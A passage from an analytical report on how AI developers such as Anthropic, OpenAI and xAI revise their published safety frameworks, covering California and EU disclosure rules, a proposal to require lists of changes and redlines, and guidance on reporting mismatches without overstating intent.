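California's 30-day deadline for publishing a revision gives a developer time to loosen a rule, release a model under the new rule and only then publish the change. Anthropic narrowed its rule on insider threats on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 eight days later. If the California deadline had applied then, Anthropic could have waited until 13 June to publish the edit, three weeks after the release. Anthropic's promise in the RSP to publish a new version by its effective date is stricter.

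The penalty for failing to publish a required document is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The law doesn't specify whether ten unexplained changes would count as one violation or ten. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations to the Attorney General, and the law protects them from retaliation. They may be among the few who know whether a published justification was the real one.

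Two other provisions could be more useful for checking revisions:

- The same penalty applies to a large developer that doesn't comply with its own framework. If the framework includes a promise to publish a changelog, breaking that promise might be a violation. Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as violating a framework "remains legally unclear".
- Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that described a much weaker safeguard as a clarification might break this rule, but the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

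The law also lists ten topics that every framework must cover, including outside assessment, security and how the developer updates the framework. A developer that deleted its whole section on outside assessors could be in breach even if it justified the deletion well. But the law doesn't require firm commitments on these topics, so a developer that only changed "will" to "may" would at most have to justify the edit.

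### The EU's changelog

The EU's requirements for developers are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which covers the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that don't adhere to it must show compliance with the EU's AI Act by other means. According to Zhu, signatories must include a changelog with each framework update, stating how and why the framework changed. They must also send the update to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, within five business days. METR (2025) gives the changelog its own section in a sample framework based on the code.

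The public may see less than the AI Office does. The code's commitments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, require signatories to publish summarised versions of their frameworks only "as necessary". OpenAI, for example, describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its framework under the code. Someone who compares two editions of a summary can't tell whether the company changed a commitment or only changed how much of it to publish. The AI Office can check the full texts, and Zhu notes that the office already has what it needs to calculate an omission rate for every signatory.

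The code's duties are also new. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026. Enforcement can include requests for information, access to models and recalls. Every revision Zhu traced came before enforcement began.

### How developers turned the duties into text

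A company can write a separate document to meet these laws, so its best-known safety policy may not be the one they cover. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which may go beyond legal requirements. California law may therefore not require OpenAI to justify the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that it announced in August 2026. But the two documents aren't fully separate, because OpenAI writes that they "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for governance details. It is unclear whether rewriting that appendix would count as modifying the Frontier Governance Framework.

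Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company's legal department oversees updates and decides which are required. OpenAI presents material updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It promises to record "changes and justifications for material updates" in a changelog and publish them within thirty days. This promise goes further than California's law because it covers the changes as well as the reasons. Since California requires developers to comply with their frameworks, OpenAI may now have a legal duty to publish both. OpenAI doesn't define "material" either.

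Zhu reports that Anthropic makes a similar promise in its Frontier Compliance Framework, with wording very close to California's. The document's changelog, which Zhu reproduces, has three entries for revisions:

| Version | What Anthropic reports changing | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 2 March 2026 | Risk tiers in all four categories, with new tiers for manipulation | "Evolving threat models and capability assessments" |
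| 1.2, 8 June 2026 | Thresholds for automated research and for new chemical and biological weapons; minor terminology | To reflect the threat models better and clarify how the research threshold works |
| 2, 24 July 2026 | The automated research threshold again; minor terminology | To align with RSP 3.4 |

The entries show which thresholds changed but not whether they became easier or harder to reach. "Evolving threat models" could explain moving any tier in either direction. The July entry cites the RSP as its reason, so a reader has to look for the explanation in the RSP's changelog. The June entry mentions RSP 3.1 and 3.2 but not 3.3, the version in which Anthropic revised the weapons threshold for the same stated reason.

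Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier versions, so people outside the company need a saved copy to check these entries. Zhu treats this as a separate pattern of disclosure.

Anthropic changed the automated research threshold in the RSP on 2 April but didn't revise it in the compliance document until 8 June, so the two documents apparently had different thresholds for 67 days. This may not break the thirty-day rule if only the compliance document is Anthropic's framework under California law. But in that case, the law may have required no explanation of the February rewrite of the RSP beyond the short entry of 2 March, which doesn't mention the promise to pause.

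xAI's revision of 30 June 2026 raises a more direct question. Zhu found 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened or removed commitments, and no published account. If California's law covers xAI and the revision was a material modification, xAI had to publish a justification by 30 July. Zhu was still collecting documents in September. The law requires developers to publish it "clearly and conspicuously", so a justification that a careful search missed might not comply anyway. Still, Zhu's search isn't proof that xAI published nothing, and Zhu didn't assess whether the company broke the law.

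### Whether a justification is enough

Readers can test a reason only if they know which edit it explains. California's law doesn't guarantee this, because it lets a developer give one reason for a whole revision. The table gives explanations of Microsoft's change to how often it discusses improving its framework, as they might read under different legal duties. The second row is Microsoft's actual entry, and the others are invented.

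| Type of account | What Microsoft would publish | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | "We revised the framework to align with regulatory obligations" | A general reason |
| Changelog of how and why | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | The subject of the edit and a reason |
| Redline | "Every six months" crossed out and "At least every twelve months" inserted | The exact edit |
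| List of changes with directions | "Discussions of improvements: from every six months to at least every twelve. Weaker." | The edit and its direction |

A redline or list doesn't give the reason for a change, so it would have to accompany the justification. With both, a reader could ask whether any regulation required the longer interval.

A justification can also help the developer. Google DeepMind could have defended its April 2026 switch from yearly updates to yearly reviews by citing California's law, which requires developers to "review and, as appropriate, update" their frameworks.

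Zhu found no fall in omissions after California's duty took effect, though the sample is small.

### A duty to list each change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment, and its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. This would help most with removed commitments, because the new version may contain nothing to alert the reader. In Zhu's data, developers did not clearly identify 23 of 31 removals in their accounts of the changes. Zhu also argues that auditors need such a list. Without one, an auditor who compares a company's conduct with its current policy will accept every unannounced weakening as part of the baseline.

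The list would probably add more about governance and testing methods than about the range of risks a developer evaluates. In their accounts, developers failed to clearly identify 78% of material changes to governance and 72% of those to testing methods, compared with 46% of those to the range of risks. Zhu didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance, but they are plausible because a company announcing a new policy is more likely to discuss which dangers it covers than who signs a report.

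The case for requiring redlines is that software can produce them and they don't depend on the developer's view of what matters. Zhu writes that a redline satisfies the proposed duty "mechanically". That seems overstated, because the duty includes giving the direction of each change, which a redline doesn't show. Redlines are also little help when a developer rewrites the whole policy.

Requiring both a redline and a list of changes would work better. A reader could then find omissions from the list by checking it against the passages marked in the redline, which is much quicker than tracing every commitment.

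### Objections to the proposal

The time required is probably the weakest objection. At fifteen minutes each, writing up the 86 material changes in RSP 3.0 would take about 22 hours. Legal review could take longer because a wrong label might count as a misleading statement, but California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should cover honest mistakes.

Zhu's checks suggest that people could label the direction of a revision fairly consistently, though developers might also object that direction is a matter of opinion. On the fifty-row sample, the two Claude models agreed with Zhu about what happened to each commitment (alpha of 0.92) far more than about whether the developer had announced a change. Both models followed Zhu's rules, so their agreement is evidence that the rules are usable but doesn't show that they are right. Developers could label difficult cases as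 mixed and explain why.

A disclosure duty can also become a formality. Zhu warns that a developer might publish a redline of every edit without flagging the important ones. A list of changes that includes every minor correction would similarly obscure them. Limiting the list to material changes avoids this but lets the developer decide what is material, so the law would need to define the term. Zhu's six dimensions are a reasonable place to start.

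The most serious objection is that developers would write vaguer commitments. California can already fine a large developer for breaking its framework, which gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises, and having to label any later loosening as "weaker" would give them another. OpenAI's clause on outside experts in the Frontier Governance Framework begins "We may solicit", which would be hard to violate. The duty would discourage developers from making existing promises vaguer, because they would have to list those edits. But they could still start with vague promises, or keep their precise ones in a voluntary policy that the law doesn't cover. If the law covered voluntary policies too, some companies might stop publishing them. Minimum standards for what a framework must promise would address vagueness more directly than any rule about revisions.

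Developers might also revise less often, or save up small changes for one large revision that is harder to follow. Anthropic published redlines for four updates between April and July 2026, so doing so evidently didn't discourage it from revising. But Anthropic did this voluntarily, and a company that had to label its own edits as weakenings might hesitate more. That hesitation might make a developer reconsider a poor edit, but it could also keep an outdated test in force because nobody wanted to announce its removal. California's annual review offers some protection, but developers have to make updates only "as appropriate". For a small update, a redline and one line per material change should be enough, which would give developers less reason to wait.

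## Deciding what a mismatch shows and how to report it

An edit marked "unexplained" or "contradicted" in the table can come about in several ordinary ways, and each leaves different evidence. It makes sense to look for that evidence before writing anything about what the company intended.

### Rival explanations

| Possible explanation | Public evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The drafters overlooked the clause | The developer restores it after someone points out the gap |
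| The writer summarised the revision by theme | The account also leaves out improvements |
| The drafters thought the clause redundant | Another text already in force required the same thing |
| Practice had changed before the text did | Reports on earlier models show that the company had stopped |
| Practice never changed | Reports on later models show that the company still does it |
| Lawyers advised the edit | Firm promises become discretionary across unrelated subjects, perhaps as a law takes effect |
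| The developer preferred not to give its reason | Someone involved later gives a different reason, or internal records emerge |

A developer's claim that it omitted a clause through a drafting error is fairly easy to test by checking the next version of the policy. If the clause is still missing, the developer has decided to drop it, even if the first omission was a mistake.

Evidence about practice can count for or against a developer. If OpenAI ignored several promises before removing them in 2025, as Stein-Perlman believed, it had broken them while they were in force. If a company still does what a removed promise required, the public has lost the promise but not yet any protection. Frameworks alone can't show whether a company followed them, and Stelling and colleagues list the possible gap between documents and practice as a limitation of their scores.

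Legal advice is usually confidential, so outsiders will rarely find more than a pattern. Unstated reasons sometimes become public later, as when Karnofsky gave one for RSP 3.0 in a personal account.

Several explanations may fit the same edit. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 safeguards. It had been using ASL-3 safeguards for nine months by then, so the drafters may have thought the clause had served its purpose. They may also have had another arrangement with the government, or accidentally left the sentence out when they rewrote the whole policy. A published agreement from before the revision would suggest that the clause was redundant, and a later report of a notification would show that the practice had continued. Without such evidence, a reviewer can defend only the finding that version 3.0 lacks the promise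 and that Anthropic doesn't mention the removal in its account of the changes.

### Structural secrecy

Zhu uses two theories of organisations to interpret the omissions. One is structural secrecy, from Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, about why NASA launched the space shuttle that exploded in January 1986. She defines it in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) as the way an organisation's structure "impedes knowledge and understanding of activities in the workplace". Specialists can't see most of one another's work, and the summaries they exchange "condense and omit information". The shuttle had 60 million parts, so NASA's senior managers relied on briefings from the engineers whose work they were reviewing.

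A changelog's author may similarly know the sections their own team revised and little about the rest. We would then expect uneven omissions, such as a changelog that lists every edit to the security section and hardly any to governance. Zhu argues that we have no reason under this theory to expect the omissions to favour the company.

Vaughan's research also gives reason to be careful about inferring motive. A presidential commission found that NASA managers had violated rules before the launch, which made the decision look like a calculated response to schedule pressure. Vaughan worked through an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents and concluded that those actions had followed the rules. She called the disaster the result of "mistake, not misconduct". Not everyone accepts her reading of the launch, but someone comparing two versions of a safety framework has far less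 evidence about intent than either she or the commission had.

### Decoupling

The other theory begins with *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which argues that organisations adopt many official programmes and procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not these help with the work. When the official structure conflicts with the work, organisations tend to keep both and loosen the connection between them, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Hospitals, for example, may try to ignore information on cure rates. The people involved can still be sincere, and Meyer and Rowan describe the resulting confidence and good faith as "in no way fraudulent".

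Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, adds that an organisation facing conflicting demands can meet one with talk, another with decisions and a third with what it produces. He studied a Swedish town whose politicians put a new school at the top of a list of 44 investments before an election. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians ranked it next to last. The budget included four other projects, and the following year the town carried out only one of them, a new town hall. Each stage satisfied different people. Brunsson stresses that no individual has to be inconsistent, because different groups can do the talking, the deciding and the producing.

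AI developers also face conflicting demands for caution and speed. Zhu reasons that a developer in this position will describe what it adds to its safety policy and say less about what it loosens, so readers will find the loosened clauses harder to notice.

That prediction goes beyond the original theory. Meyer and Rowan describe a gap between official structure and actual work, whereas Zhu compares public texts with one another. In Meyer and Rowan's terms, the safety framework is part of the official structure. A company whose practice no longer matched a strict promise could leave the promise in place, so weakening the text may mean that the promise was still constraining someone, or that the company expected somebody to enforce it. Testing for decoupling in the original sense requires evidence from outside the published text. Brandtner's *Decoupling Under Scrutiny* compares a survey of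 nonprofits with five million words from their websites. The equivalent for AI developers would be to compare their frameworks with records of how they tested and released their models.

### Which theory the omissions support

Zhu thinks the higher omission rate for weakenings fits decoupling better than structural secrecy. Seven of the eight revisions with an account show this pattern, but the numbers within each are small. Four of the seven (Anthropic's 2026 revision and those of OpenAI, Microsoft and Naver) contain only two to four strengthenings each, and the pattern in each would reverse if the developer had failed to clearly announce one more strengthening.

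The pattern also depends on counting vague mentions as omissions, where the coding was least reliable. This doesn't refute decoupling, because a company that wanted to soften bad news might well mention it vaguely.

New commitments provide some support for the idea that developers advertise what they add. Developers failed to clearly announce 62% of them, roughly midway between the rates for strengthenings and weakenings. Meta's long 2026 revision accounts for 42 of those 94 cases. Without Meta, the rate is 55% for new commitments, 54% for strengthenings, and 70% for weakenings.

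However, division of labour could make weakenings less visible than new safeguards without anyone trying to protect the company's image. The specialists who designed a safeguard may also write the entry about it, while nobody has the job of describing what was removed. Someone who summarises the new text also won't see the deleted clauses. Structural secrecy can therefore produce a directional pattern too, so the asymmetry doesn't distinguish well between the two theories.

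Some of the best-known weakenings also fit poorly with decoupling, because the developers disclosed them. Meta listed its looser rule for high-risk models, and Anthropic explained why it was giving up some unilateral commitments. Perhaps both companies knew that critics would find these edits anyway.

A better test would compare weakenings with strengthenings on the same subject in the same revision, since the same people presumably knew about both. If the gap persisted, decoupling would look more likely. Zhu's released spreadsheet would allow this comparison, although many of the groups would be very small. For now, the asymmetry is a good reason to look carefully for unannounced weakenings, but it isn't enough to accuse a particular company of hiding one.

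### When the stated reason fits every edit

Readers can also be too trusting. A developer that wants to cut costs could choose a respectable reason first, then make only the edits that this reason supports. Every row of the table would then be marked "explained" even though the reason was a pretext.

Another check is whether the developer later acts as though the reason were true. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations, saying the old schedule had put frequency ahead of quality. Its later evaluations should therefore be more thorough. If they aren't, the reason becomes less convincing, though other work may have used up the time saved.

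A series of reasonable edits can also add up to a change that nobody would have accepted at the start. Vaughan describes how this happened at NASA. When the shuttle's rocket boosters came back damaged, engineers analysed each problem, found a local cause and judged the risk acceptable. Each decision seemed logical given the previous ones, but the amount of damage NASA treated as normal kept growing. Someone who compares only successive versions of a framework could miss a similar drift, so it helps to also compare the first version with the current one. For example, Anthropic gave reasons for changing its AI research threshold in April and July 2026, but readers need the October 2024 definition to judge how far the threshold has moved overall.

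A developer can also be honest about a bad reason. It might truthfully write that it ended outside review because the reviewers had delayed a launch, even though they were supposed to be able to delay launches.

### Rules for reporting a finding

A published finding should quote both clauses and give the version and date of each. If the developer replaced a file without changing its label, the finding should also identify which copy it quotes. It should list the accounts searched and the date of the search, since "Anthropic never mentioned this" is a much broader claim than "the changelog and announcement do not mention this".

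Changes that strengthen the policy should appear in the main findings, not just in an attached spreadsheet. A list of ten weakened clauses may be accurate and still mislead readers if the same revision contained eight improvements. If there is only room for a selection of changes, the author should explain how they chose it.

Before publishing, it's worth sending the developer both quotations and asking whether the comparison is right, whether the commitment moved elsewhere, and why the company made the edit. The reply may correct the finding, but it shouldn't change the result for disclosure, because readers of the original account didn't have the reply. The author should also label any reason first given in the reply as a later explanation. If the developer doesn't answer, the author can report that but shouldn't treat it as an admission.

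The verb should match the evidence:

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The account "does not mention" the edit | A search of the whole account |
| The reason "does not explain" the edit, or explains only part of it | A comparison of the reason with both clauses |
| The reason "conflicts with" the edit | A reason that predicts something incompatible with the edit |
| The developer "weakened" the commitment | A case in which the old clause required more than the new one |
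| The developer "stopped" doing something | Evidence of its practice before and after |
| The developer "hid" the edit | Internal records or testimony about intent |

Zhu keeps a public errata file that records the date, the affected row and the reason for each correction, and promises to correct any code that a developer shows to be wrong. Smaller projects can do the same in a dated note. The note should name the document that prompted the correction, which Obsolete's correction about an Anthropic redline did not do, and retract only the part that was wrong.

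Here is an invented sentence that goes too far, based on a real edit:

> In February 2026, Anthropic secretly scrapped its independent security audits.

"Secretly" is a claim about intent. "Scrapped its audits" is a claim about practice, but the old clause required Anthropic to develop plans for audits, and its text can't show whether any took place. The sentence also leaves out the later compliance document, in which Anthropic describes independent review. A corrected version is longer and less exciting:

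In version 2.2 of its RSP (14 May 2025), Anthropic committed to developing plans to "audit and assess the design and implementation of the security program". Version 3.0 (24 February 2026) has no equivalent clause, though it includes a promise to maintain Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. In its Frontier Compliance Framework of 24 July 2026, Anthropic says that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", but that passage omits several details of the earlier clause. Neither the announcement nor the changelog entry for version 3.0 mentions the change to the audit commitment.
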